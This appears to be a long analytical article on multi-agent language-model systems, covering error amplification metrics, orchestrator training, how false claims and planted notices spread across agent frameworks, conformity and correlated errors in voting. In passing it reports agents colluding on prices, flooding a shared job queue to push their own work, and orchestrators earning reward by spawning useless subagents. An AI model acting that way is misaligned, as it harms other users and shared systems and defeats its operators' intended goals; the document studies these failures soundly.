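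To measure this, Anthropic calculated how much code each agent shared with others. If an agent wrote a proportion $p_f$ of file $f$, its score is

$$\text{sharing} = \frac{\sum_f p_f\,(1 - p_f)}{\sum_f p_f}$$

An agent that wrote all of one file and half of another scores $0.25/1.5 \approx 0.17$, and one that worked only on its own files scores 0. Among the five models, only Sonnet 5 had a relatively high sharing score while merging most of its work. A high merge rate doesn't show that agents can work together, since they can also achieve one by staying out of each other's files. That may be good enough for jobs that divide cleanly into files.

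Agents can also get in each other's way before they write any code. In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents using the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) called "mvp-game-loop". Telling each agent which part to start with, or starting them one after another, might prevent this.

### Planners and workers in long coding runs

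Roles seemed to matter more when Cursor had hundreds of agents build a web browser from scratch. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that all agents at first had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. To stop two agents from taking the same task, each had to lock the file before changing it. Agents held locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. A system without locks worked better, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard parts.

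Cursor then separated the roles. A planner designed the work, an executor led it, workers carried out the tasks, and a judge decided whether to continue. This solved many of the problems, but the group had to wait for the slowest worker. In the next version, a single executor planned, assigned, reviewed and merged everything. It became overloaded and sometimes stopped creating new agents or did the work itself.

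In Cursor's final design, planners write no code. A planner can give part of its area to a subplanner, which can do the same. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code, and reports to the planner that requested the task. Workers don't talk to each other. Cursor removed an agent that had checked and merged everyone's changes, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. The system ran for a week and made up to about 1,000 commits (saved changes) per hour.

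Here too, strict checks slowed the group down. When Cursor required every commit to be free of errors, one small mistake could stop work as many agents rushed to fix it. Lin then allowed some errors and suggests a final round of repairs before release. This fits with Yang's finding that a strict reviewer can have drawbacks, but Lin gives no error counts to support the claim that the error rate stayed low and steady.

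Cursor changed prompts, models and designs along the way and ran no controlled comparison, so we can't tell from its account how much of the improvement came from the roles. Cursor also assigned the planner and worker roles itself, so they didn't emerge from the models. Lin suggests that the resemblance to human software teams is emergent, because nobody had trained the models to organise in this way, but how the planners divided up the work on the browser is a better candidate for emergence.

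### Training a model to delegate

A designer can also train the orchestrator, as Epoch AI expected in 2025. One of the most detailed public accounts comes from Kimi, the AI service of the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its model K2.5 can start up to 100 subagents and run up to 1,500 tool calls without predefined roles. During training, only the orchestrator learns, while the subagents stay frozen. Its reward has three parts:

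$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term rewards a good final result. With that term alone, an orchestrator tends to do everything with one agent, which Kimi calls "serial collapse". The first term therefore rewards it for starting subagents. But then it can earn reward by starting many subagents that do nothing useful, so the second term rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. During training, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink to zero, leaving only the reward for the final result.

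Kimi also measures time in a way that discourages pointless splitting:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_t \bigl(m_t + \max_i s_{i,t}\bigr)$$

Here $m_t$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes at stage $t$, and $s_{i,t}$ is the number subagent $i$ takes, so among the subagents, only the slowest at each stage adds to the total. If the orchestrator takes 2 steps and its subagents take 10 and 6, the total is 12. Splitting the 10-step part into two 5-step parts reduces the total to 8, but splitting the 6-step part instead leaves it at 12.

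Kimi reports that its swarm finishes broad web searches up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, though not necessarily with less computation. For the next version, K2.6, Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives limits of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) treats these larger numbers as a product description, not as new evidence about training, and notes that the full training method is not public. *E³-Orch* (2026) also trains only the orchestrator, rewarding it for good results, low cost and plans that other agents can execute.

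In *SwarmBench*, K2.5 ran more subagents at once than the other nine orchestrators, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash saved more time by working in parallel. K2.5 did fairly well on tasks that depend on choosing and instructing subagents, but its average accuracy across all tasks was 32.8%, the second lowest of the ten. Gao and colleagues tested it in their own harness with other models as subagents, so K2.5 may do better in the system it was trained for. The result still suggests that learning to start many agents is easier than learning to use their work well.

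## Measuring whether a group amplifies or dampens errors

The more parts a job has, the more likely it is that one of them goes wrong. Suppose the orchestrator splits the bus report into $n$ subtasks. Each fails with probability $p$, the failures are independent, and a single failed subtask ruins the report. The report comes out right only if every subtask does, so the chance of failure is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

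With $p = 0.02$ and $n = 10$, this is $1 - 0.98^{10} = 18.3\%$. With 50 subtasks it is 64%.

The failure rate in this formula depends on the number of parts and the risk in each, not on the number of agents, so it is not an argument against groups. One agent that does all ten parts itself, with the same 2% risk for each, also fails 18.3% of the time. The solo baseline therefore has to do the same job as the group. If we compared ten agents writing the whole report with one agent writing a tenth of it, we would blame the group for failures caused by the length of the job.

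Suppose a lone agent has a 2% chance of failing each of ten subtasks, so it fails the whole task $1 - 0.98^{10} = 18.3\%$ of the time. If a group splits the subtasks into a chain with nine handovers, and each handover loses something essential 1% of the time, the failure rate rises to $1 - 0.98^{10} \times 0.99^{9} = 25.4\%$. If a verifier then catches and repairs half of the failed reports, the rate falls to 12.7%. In this example, the group does better than the lone agent only because of the final check.

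It is also doubtful that the subtasks fail independently, since copies of one model may all misread the same ambiguous page in the same way. If the ten subtasks always failed together, the report would fail only 2% of the time. Real groups fall somewhere between independence and always failing together, and we can find out where only by measuring.

### The failure ratio

Task-level error amplification compares the two failure rates directly:

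$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{1 - P_{\text{group}}}{1 - P_{\text{solo}}}$$

Here $P$ is the share of tasks completed successfully. A value above 1 means that the group fails more often than the solo baseline.

We can work this out from the average success rates that Kim and colleagues published. For independent groups on sequential planning in Minecraft, the factor is $0.830 / 0.432 = 1.92$. For centralized groups on financial analysis, it is $0.369 / 0.651 = 0.57$. The same calculation for all six benchmarks gives these factors:

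| Benchmark | Single agent's failure rate | Factor, independent groups | Factor, centralized groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 65.1% | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 68.2% | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| Workbench | 37.1% | 1.19 | 1.02 |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.6% | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 47.8% | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| PlanCraft (Minecraft) | 43.2% | 1.92 | 1.66 |

Centralized groups had the lower factor on five of the six benchmarks, but the kind of task mattered more than the topology. Both designs reduced failures in finance, and both increased them by more than half in Minecraft. I therefore distrust any single number for how much groups in general amplify errors.

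The ratio can also differ considerably from the change in success rate. On web research (BrowseComp-Plus), independent groups succeeded 35% less often than single agents but failed only 16% more often, because the single agents were already failing on two thirds of the tasks.

The ratio of a group's failure rate to a solo agent's cannot exceed one divided by the solo failure rate. The maximum is 2 if the solo agent fails half the time, but a bad group could score 20 if the solo agent fails 5% of the time. Two ratios from different baselines are hard to compare unless both failure rates appear next to them.

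### What 17.2 and 4.4 measure

Two widely quoted figures from the same paper are far larger, at 17.2 for independent groups and 4.4 for centralized ones. These cannot be failure ratios, because single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average across Kim and colleagues' experiments, so even a group that failed every time would have a ratio of only 1.87.

The large figures are trace-level factors. They estimate, from the tokens in the records of runs, how much extra work coordination failures cause. The paper puts its task-level factors at about 1.1 to 1.3, and the average success rates give values that are lower still for most topologies:

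| | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace-level factor | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Task-level factor, from average success rates | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

Independent agents failed about 18% more often than single agents, and the other groups failed about as often as single agents. The claim that independent agents "amplify errors 17 times" is therefore wrong if it means that they fail 17 times as often.

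The 17.2 figure is puzzling even as a measure of extra work. Independent agents exchange no messages, and the paper's count of error types lists their coordination failures as 0%. They took only 58% more turns than a single agent, so it is hard to see which coordination failures could have caused so much extra work. The paper also assigns each topology one trace-level value for all six benchmarks, so the factor cannot explain why the same topology helps on one task and hurts on another. By itself, the factor did not significantly predict success (p = 0.658).

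Kim and colleagues measured factual errors separately, with a checker for each benchmark. Groups whose agents check one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average, and groups whose agents work independently made 4.6% more. Yet the checking groups failed on about as many tasks as single agents. Perhaps the errors they caught did not determine whether a task succeeded, or perhaps the overhead of coordination offset the benefit.

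The effect also varied by type of error, which an average over all errors would hide. Omissions, where an agent forgets something already established, fell from 15.8–25.2% in single agents to 8.3% in centralized groups. Accumulated calculation errors fell less, from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%, and in hybrid groups they rose to 26.4%.

The independent groups in this experiment pooled their answers without comparing them, and a vote could have greatly reduced their errors. Suppose three agents are each wrong 20% of the time, independently of one another. If one wrong answer spoils the pooled result, the group fails $1 - 0.8^3 = 48.8\%$ of the time. With a majority vote, it fails only when at least two agents are wrong, which happens 10.4% of the time.

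The vote seems to halve the failure rate because the comparison is with a single agent that answers only once. With the budget of three agents, a single agent could also answer three times and take the majority. Under the same assumptions it would also fail 10.4% of the time, so the voting group's factor against that baseline is 1.

### A chain that removed errors and some facts

A failure ratio shows whether the group as a whole did better or worse, but not what happened to a mistake as it passed between agents. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual claims through 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three, on ten topics such as DNA and the Roman Empire. (A *hallucination* is a statement that a model makes up or cannot support.) Each agent read the question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own answer.

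The researchers split every answer into individual claims. They scored each claim by comparing it with reference facts and by asking a language model whether it was supported. An answer's hallucination score is the average of its claims' scores and ranges from 0 to 1.

In chains of three agents, the score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, which is evidence that errors don't have to grow as agents pass text along. But factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. In chains of two, the score fell less, from 0.413 to 0.345, and accuracy hardly changed.

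An agent can lower its hallucination score by saying less, so the score and the amount of useful information can fall together. If four of the ten claims in a draft of the bus report are unsupported, deleting those four brings the share of unsupported claims to zero. Also deleting three true claims leaves the share at zero, but the council learns less.

Agents corrected 35.2% of the claims the researchers traced and made another 19.4% less wrong. They left 21.3% as wrong as before and made 7.3% worse. In 15.2% of cases, they deleted a claim or "overcorrected" it, meaning they distorted or dropped something that had been true.

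It is less clear how much of the improvement came from having a group. Jamshidi and colleagues report an amplification factor of 0.645 for the chains of three, but this is the last agent's score divided by the first agent's, not a comparison with a solo baseline.

GPT-5.3's average score is the same as the average for first agents, and LLaMA-3-70B's is the same as the score of the last agents in the chains of three. GPT-5.3 therefore seems to have gone first in every chain, with LLaMA last in the longer ones, so the drop may partly be due to LLaMA making fewer unsupported claims.

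Other results in the paper allow a rough breakdown:

| Arrangement | Final hallucination score |
|---|---|
| One agent, one answer | 0.418 |
| One model revising its own answer | 0.371 |
| Three models, GPT-5.3 last | 0.326–0.338 |
| Three models, LLaMA-3-70B last | 0.263–0.271 |

The matching single-agent score suggests that the model that revised its own answer was GPT-5.3. If so, about a third of the drop came from revision alone, roughly a quarter from involving other models, and the rest from putting LLaMA at the end. A run in which LLaMA alone revises its own work on the same budget would test this much better than my subtraction.

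### How far a disturbance spreads

Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026), in *HARP*, measure how much one disturbed component affects the rest of a system. They run the same request twice from the same starting state, once normally and once with one or more agents or their shared information altered. For each agent, they score how far its output in the altered run departs from its output in the clean run. The score covers numbers, names, wording and whether the agent approves the request, and it includes ratings by two AI judges. They then calculate

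$$\text{harm amplification} = \frac{\text{sum of the scores of all agents}}{\text{sum of the scores of the altered agents}}$$

For example, suppose someone alters the costs subagent. If its score is 0.2, the orchestrator's is 0.3 and the other subagent's is 0, the ratio is $0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5$.

The altered agents count in both sums, so the ratio is never below 1, and it equals 1 if every other agent ignores the disturbance. The ratio can therefore show that errors were contained, but not that they were reduced. A value above 1 does not mean that the group did worse than a single agent.

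A high ratio does not necessarily mean serious damage. Rahman and colleagues tested a simulated financial assistant with seven specialist agents. Without any defence, altering one agent gave the highest ratio, 3.91, but the lowest average damage, 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Delayed alterations that affected several agents gave a ratio of only 1.49 but the highest damage, 0.49. Much of the difference in ratios arises because altering more agents increases the sum in the denominator.

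A more awkward problem is that the score can count a good response as harm. If an agent notices a suspicious number and blocks a payment, its behavior differs from the clean run, and the rule-based part of the score adds that difference to the total. The ratio helps show how far a disturbance spreads, but someone still has to check how the agents responded to it.

### Predicting the path of an injected error

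Paired runs can also help predict how an error will spread. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, run a question once as it is and once with an error inserted, such as a changed date or quantity. Another language model then compares the two runs and scores how much each agent's input and output changed, from 0 to 1, with separate scores for factual errors, hallucinations, departures from the source and irrelevance to the task.

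From many such pairs, the researchers estimate two things for each agent. One is how strongly an error in a source or in another agent's message shows up in this agent's input. The other is how much of the change in its input survives in its output. Their method, REPA, then multiplies these local responses along the workflow to predict the change in the final answer. With only one kind of error, the model for agent $v$ is

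$$x_v^{\text{in}} = b_v z + \sum_u a_{vu}\, x_u^{\text{out}}, \qquad x_v^{\text{out}} = m_v\, x_v^{\text{in}}$$

The injected error has size $z$ and reaches agent $v$ directly with strength $b_v$. A change in agent $u$'s output reaches agent $v$ with strength $a_{vu}$, and agent $v$ passes on a share $m_v$ of what reaches it. The full method uses matrices in place of these numbers, because one kind of error can turn into another.

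In this example, which uses made-up values, a subagent reads a web page and summarises it for an orchestrator, which writes the report. The page contains an error of size 0.8. The subagent reads the page directly ($b_1 = 1$) and passes on half of any change ($m_1 = 0.5$). The summary reaches the orchestrator at a strength of $a_{21} = 0.9$, and the orchestrator passes on 60% of any change ($m_2 = 0.6$). In one version the orchestrator sees only the summary, and in the other it also reads the page itself ($b_2 = 0.7$).

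| Size of the change in | Only the subagent reads the page | Both agents read the page |
|---|---|---|
| The subagent's input | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The subagent's summary | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The orchestrator's input | $0.9 \times 0.40 = 0.36$ | $0.36 + 0.7 \times 0.80 = 0.92$ |
| The report | $0.6 \times 0.36 = 0.22$ | $0.6 \times 0.92 = 0.55$ |

The agents and their tendencies are the same in both columns, but the report's error is two and a half times as large when both agents read the bad page.

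Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in real runs. They tested three Qwen models in six workflows, including chains, debates and votes, on questions that require combining facts from several documents. When every agent that used the shared input saw a factual error, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent saw it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points, likely because the other agents still had a correct version to compare it with.

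The effect of a shared error also depended on the workflow. With Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy under a shared error fell from 38% to 8% when the agents formed a mesh, but only from 34% to 28% when they worked in a feedback loop.

To test REPA's predictions, the researchers ranked the experimental conditions by how strongly the final answer responded to the error, and compared that ranking with REPA's. The average rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A direct regression from the injected error to the final answer, which leaves out the agents in between, reached 0.47.

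That gap probably overstates the value of following the agents. REPA's model accounts for whether an error entered through one agent or through the shared input, but the direct regression pooled the two cases, which have very different effects. A fairer comparison would use a separate regression for each case.

REPA was also much better at ranking changes than at predicting their size. Its average error in predicting size was 0.22 to 0.24, against 0.25 to 0.26 for the regression. On ErrPropBench-10, the researchers' set of 1,500 questions from ten subject areas and datasets, the rank correlation averaged 0.81. It was 0.93 for questions on DNA and 0.82 for those on photosynthesis, but the average size error was 0.02 for DNA and 0.39 for photosynthesis. A designer may be able to use REPA to tell which of two workflows is more sensitive to a bad source, but not reliably by how much.

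Yu and colleagues point out that REPA's scores are "responses to injected errors rather than task-failure probabilities". A small change in the text may make the answer wrong even when a large one would not. If nobody injects an error, then $z = 0$ and the predicted change is zero, so REPA cannot be used to predict the effects of mistakes that agents make by themselves. It also cannot show whether a group beats a single agent, because the single agents in the experiment did not get the same number of tokens as the groups.

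Fixed multipliers also describe voting poorly. When three agents vote, one wrong agent doesn't change the result, but two do. In REPA's model, each wrong agent adds its own amount of error regardless of what the others do.

For these predictions, the model that compared the runs was told which error had been injected and instructed not to use that as evidence. Knowing the error may still have made the scores more orderly than a blind comparison would have. The researchers also test REPA's usefulness separately, by using it to choose where to repair a workflow.

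### A protocol for a sound measurement

To find out whether a particular group amplifies errors, I would do the following:

1. Choose complete tasks and decide what counts as failure before running anything. Count missing facts as well as false ones, so that agents cannot improve their score by leaving things out.
2. Give one agent the same tasks, tools and total budget, including the tokens that the group spends on messages. Let it use the surplus to revise its work, or to answer several times and take a vote. If the group mixes models, test each of them alone.
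3. Hide from the person or model that scores the results whether they came from the group or the single agent.
4. Report both failure rates, their ratio and its uncertainty. If a group fails on 30 of 100 tasks and a single agent on 40, the ratio is 0.75, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.51 to 1.10 if we treat the two sets of runs as independent. With 400 tasks and the same rates, it runs from 0.62 to 0.91.
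5. Repeat some tasks with a known error inserted, once in a single agent's input and once in a source that all agents read. Also compare pairs of runs without any inserted error, because a model's output can vary by chance.
6. Record what happens to each inserted error and to a sample of true claims. The agents may correct, keep or delete either.
7. Change one feature at a time and run the tasks again. Removing the step where agents compare answers, or reversing the order of the models, can show which part of the design made the difference.

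## How a false claim spreads and becomes the group's answer

Suppose the costs subagent in the bus report reads an outdated web page and writes that a charger costs half its real price. At first the error is in one message and is easy to fix. Once the orchestrator has built a budget on it and the other subagent has repeated it, an agent that checks the figure will find three documents that agree. To understand how this happens, we need to know how a claim passes from one agent to the next, and why agents accept it when they could have known better.

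### Repeated exposure

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models a single false claim as spreading much like an infection. Each agent is a point in a network, and an arrow from agent $j$ to agent $i$ means that $i$ reads what $j$ writes. An agent has adopted the claim if its output asserts or depends on it, but not if the output mentions the claim only to reject it.

If $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ holds the claim in round $t$, then in the next round

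$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1 - s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1 - \prod_{j}\bigl(1 - \beta\, s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where the product runs over all agents $j$ whose messages $i$ reads. $\beta$ is the chance that hearing the claim from one agent is enough to adopt it, and $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops it again in a given round. The square bracket is the chance that at least one exposure succeeds. With $\beta = 0.2$, an agent that reads one convinced colleague adopts the claim 20% of the time, and one that reads four adopts it $1 - 0.8^4 = 59\%$ of the time.

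While few agents hold the claim, the equation is nearly linear, and the claim grows if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

The matrix $A$ records who reads whom, and its spectral radius $\rho(A)$ measures how strongly messages circulate. For five agents, $\rho(A)$ is 0 in a one-way chain, 2 in a star (an orchestrator that exchanges messages with four subagents) and 4 in a full mesh.

As an example, take $\beta = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.5$, and start with one agent that holds the claim: the first in the chain, the orchestrator in the star, or any agent in the mesh. The equation gives these expected numbers of believers:

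| Topology | $\beta\rho(A)$ | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.15 | Dies out |
| Star | 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.05 | 0.55 | Dies out |
| Mesh | 0.8 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.49 | Settles at about 1.6 |

In all three rows, the agents are equally likely to accept the claim each time they receive it, and equally quick to drop it. The mesh is the only layout where they receive it from enough other agents to accept it again as fast as they drop it.

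Xie and colleagues fitted the model to groups of five agents over five rounds, with 20 runs per topology, and the curves match well. However, they planted a random codeword rather than a false claim, and counted an agent as infected once the codeword appeared in its output. A codeword is neither true nor false, so agents had no particular reason to drop it. Once all five agents in a run had repeated it, the researchers also counted all five as infected for the rest of the run. So it's unsurprising that the fitted $\delta$ was close to zero, between 0 and 0.025.

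This makes the threshold much less useful than the equation. If $\delta$ is almost zero, nearly any network in which messages can loop back is above the threshold. A one-way chain can never be above it, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents in the chain. A false claim can do damage in a pipeline without circulating, as long as each agent passes it on. Xie and colleagues describe their risk indicator as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor.

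### One outdated notice in six frameworks

The researchers also tested a real falsehood, a plausible but outdated notice about a data source moving. They put it in the first agent's standing instructions in six common frameworks, with groups of three or four agents. In five of them (MetaGPT, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and CAMEL), every agent came to rely on the notice. In LangChain, an average of 89.2% did. The notice spread step by step in chains, reached everyone at once in stars when the orchestrator passed it on, and reached all agents in meshes within three messages. Some groups included a reviewer, but this didn't reliably stop the spread.

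These figures are a poor guide to what happens after an ordinary mistake. Models are trained to obey their standing instructions, so the notice carried more authority than another agent's error would. When Xie and colleagues instead sent a bare false claim as a normal message, it rarely reached the final result. The main exception was MetaGPT on multi-step logic and calculation problems, where the claim reached the final result in 46.7% of tasks. Attackers who disguised the claim succeeded far more often.

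In the two star-shaped frameworks, a notice planted with the orchestrator infected every agent, while one planted with a subagent produced infection rates of only 15.9% (CrewAI) and 9.7% (LangGraph). The equation doesn't predict such a large gap, because it uses the same $\beta$ in both directions. With $\delta$ near zero, a claim that starts with a subagent should spread just as widely within a few rounds. The orchestrators apparently accepted claims from subagents less readily than subagents accepted claims from them.

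### Why a settled answer is hard to change

Xie and colleagues also describe *consensus inertia*, a group's growing resistance to correction once it has built on a false claim. By then, later steps rely on sources, assumptions and code that include the claim, so a correction contradicts all of these rather than a single sentence. This is plausible, but their experiment hardly tests it. They intervened at step 2, 4 or 6 and counted 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 "polluted rounds" up to that point. This count rises with any delay, even if the agents accept every correction immediately. A proper test would compare how often the group changes its answer after early and late corrections.

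Simpler experiments give better evidence. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two meaningless options at random. Then one agent at a time saw a list of everybody else's choices and chose again. There was no right answer, no reward, no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree. For nine of the ten models, the chance of choosing the first option followed the same curve:

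$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\tanh(\kappa m) + 1\bigr]$$

Here $m$ is the share of agents that hold the first option minus the share that hold the second, and $\kappa$ is the model's *majority force*. With $\kappa = 0$, an agent is equally likely to choose either option. With $\kappa = 3$, an agent joins the larger side 77% of the time when the group is split 30 to 20 and 97% of the time when it is split 40 to 10, so each switch to that side makes the next one more likely.

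A group of $N$ agents reaches full agreement in a reasonable time only if $\kappa$ is above roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$, which is about 3.5 for 1,000 agents. Most models' majority force weakens as the group grows, so each has a maximum size beyond which it rarely agrees. De Marzo and colleagues put this maximum at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, although they ran GPT-4 Turbo only once at that size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in August 2026 but tested models from 2024 or earlier. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, quotes De Marzo as saying that the results show a "basic ingredient" and not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

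Following the majority does no harm when the options are meaningless. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 100 pairs of real opinions and nine models that often preferred one side. This preference adds a bias $h$ to the curve, so that $m$ becomes $m + h$. With $\kappa = 2$ and $h = 0.1$, an agent in an evenly split group picks the option it favours 60% of the time. But if 95% of the group already hold the other option, the agent picks its favourite only 4% of the time, and the group stays with the other option. With a stronger bias of $h = 0.4$, the group would return to the option its agents favour.

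In the simulations, groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B always ended up preferring renewable energy to fossil fuels, whatever opinions they started with. On a question about how to classify gender, groups in which enough agents started with the disfavoured opinion usually stayed with it. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where Gemma groups can get stuck like this. In one run, adding 35 agents that never changed their opinion tipped the other 50, which kept the new opinion after the 35 were removed. The paper refers to "small numbers" of such agents, but 35 isn't small compared with 50. The agents had no memory, so the group kept its opinion only because each agent could see what the others thought.

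These were opinions. A group can correct a factual mistake if it gets evidence, but OpenAI's test agents in July 2026 hardly ever got any about their false belief about the scorer. It is less clear whether agents will deny something they can plainly see. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a version of Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people gave obviously wrong answers about the length of lines to fit in with a group. The models answered every question correctly when alone, but began to give wrong answers after reading that others had, more often if the others were described as "scientists" or "judges" than as "kids" or "chatbots". Rajasekaran and Vasileiou asked the same question many times with and without an invented consensus, and found that frontier models conform too (*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity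 in Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026).

But *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found almost no conformity when the prompt didn't identify the Asch experiment. Two Llama models followed the wrong majority in less than 1% of trials, and gpt-oss-120B began to conform only when the prompt named the experiment. A model that recognises a famous study may be reproducing its result, so conformity rates from such tests may not apply to ordinary work.

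### Bigger groups and stronger biases

In the experiments above, every agent could see the whole group. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied agents that meet only in pairs. Two agents each choose one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, and no agent is told to aim for agreement across the group.

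Almost all groups settled on one word, but not always the one their members preferred at the start. Some groups amplified a preference that single agents already had, and others developed a preference that single agents lacked. Groups could also reverse a preference. Single Llama 3.1 agents leaned toward "straight" over "gay", while groups of six or more leaned toward "gay".

Group size decided how predictable the result was. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", between which single agents were neutral, the share of runs that ended with "African" rose as follows:

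| Agents in the group | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that ended with "African" | 59.9% | 72.0% | 98.1% | 100% |

A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, where a slight bias in how agents react to their memories decides it every time. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents for one combination of model and words to around 10,000 for another. A designer who tests ten agents and then deploys a thousand may therefore see the effects of a bias that was barely visible in the test.

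Flint and colleagues could simulate such large groups because they drew each agent's choices from a table instead of running a live model at each step. The table recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for each of the 1,365 possible memories. The simulations closely matched the behavior of live agents. The study didn't test true and false claims, since both words were equally good answers. All agents in a group also ran on the same model, so we don't know how a mixed group would behave.

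This seems to contradict the study of 1,000 agents, where larger groups found it harder to agree. The results probably differ because the agents see different things. An agent that reads a list of 999 opinions follows the majority less closely, while an agent that meets one partner at a time has the same short memory to process whatever the size of the group.

### Facts that only one agent knows

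Groups can also reach a wrong answer when no agent has made a mistake. For example, four agents might have to choose between bus suppliers A and B. All four know the same three advantages of A, and each also knows one advantage of B that the others don't. Each agent therefore sees more reasons to choose A. Together they know four advantages of B, so B is the better choice, but they will only discover this if every agent mentions its private fact and takes the others' seriously.

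Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*. Anthropic gave this problem to groups of four agents, which discussed each decision and then voted. Across 400 episodes per model, only the Mythos 5 groups usually chose the better option, and all the others chose it less than half the time.

People have the same trouble. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis which found that human groups talked much more about what everyone knew than about what only one member knew. These groups were also less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had all the facts. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) found that groups of agents consistently failed on a first set of hidden profiles. They then built a benchmark of 65, using both tasks from the research on human groups and newly generated ones.

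Telling agents to trust a lone voice more is a dangerous remedy, as another Anthropic experiment shows. A listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't see. Four scouts reported on overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. The listener didn't know that any scout might be unreliable, but it could find out because a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

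If agents become more sceptical of a single dissenting report, they will be harder to fool in the second experiment but will do worse in the first, where the dissenter has the decisive fact. Making them more trusting has the opposite effect. If half of all lone dissenters are liars and the other half know something important, always ignoring them or always believing them would be wrong half the time. Agents can only do better if they consider something other than how many colleagues disagree. In these two experiments, they could have checked whether the report contradicts another agent's observations, as a lie eventually does, or adds a fact that the others could not have observed.

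Another clue is how often a source has been right before. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) described the author of a message as a professor or an ordinary person, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. In all three small models they tested, the record changed answers more than the title did. A professor with a poor record persuaded the models less than an author with no description. So models can use information about reliability, but in most groups today they don't get it. Anthropic notes that agents "enter the market with no reputation to lose".

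### Copies that make the same choice

Agents may also agree without influencing each other at all. In Anthropic's game project, for example, 18 agents picked the same branch name. In a writing workshop where Anthropic gave no guidance on what to write about, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

Agents' tendency to make the same choice is harmless when it produces a repeated title, but it can also make a shared system unusable. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents began sending automatic requests up to 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. One agent doing this would have been a nuisance, but the system became useless because every agent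 did it. In a repeated game in which players gain by cooperating but can also gain by betraying each other, the agents all chose to betray in the same round, and all lost points.

The sellers that matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board may be another example. With a private channel, they openly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, the evidence for collusion is less direct, because economic theory also predicts equal prices when identical sellers compete hard. Collusion differs in that it keeps the price well above cost. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found that sellers with no channel between them drifted toward such prices, and that warnings against collusion often failed to prevent this.

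### What a vote among copies is worth

Shared mistakes also weaken the most common safeguard, which is to ask several agents and take the majority answer. Suppose a model gets 20% of questions wrong. If its copies err independently, a majority of nine will be wrong only 2% of the time. Now suppose that one question in ten is a trap that fools every copy, and that on all other questions each copy errs independently 11.1% of the time. A single copy is still wrong on 20% of questions, because $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.111 = 0.2$, but voting helps much less:

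| Copies that vote | Wrong if errors are independent | Wrong if one question in ten fools all | Effective votes with the traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% | 1.6 |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% | 2.0 |

A thousand copies would still be wrong 10% of the time. The last column uses a formula that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies to panels of models:

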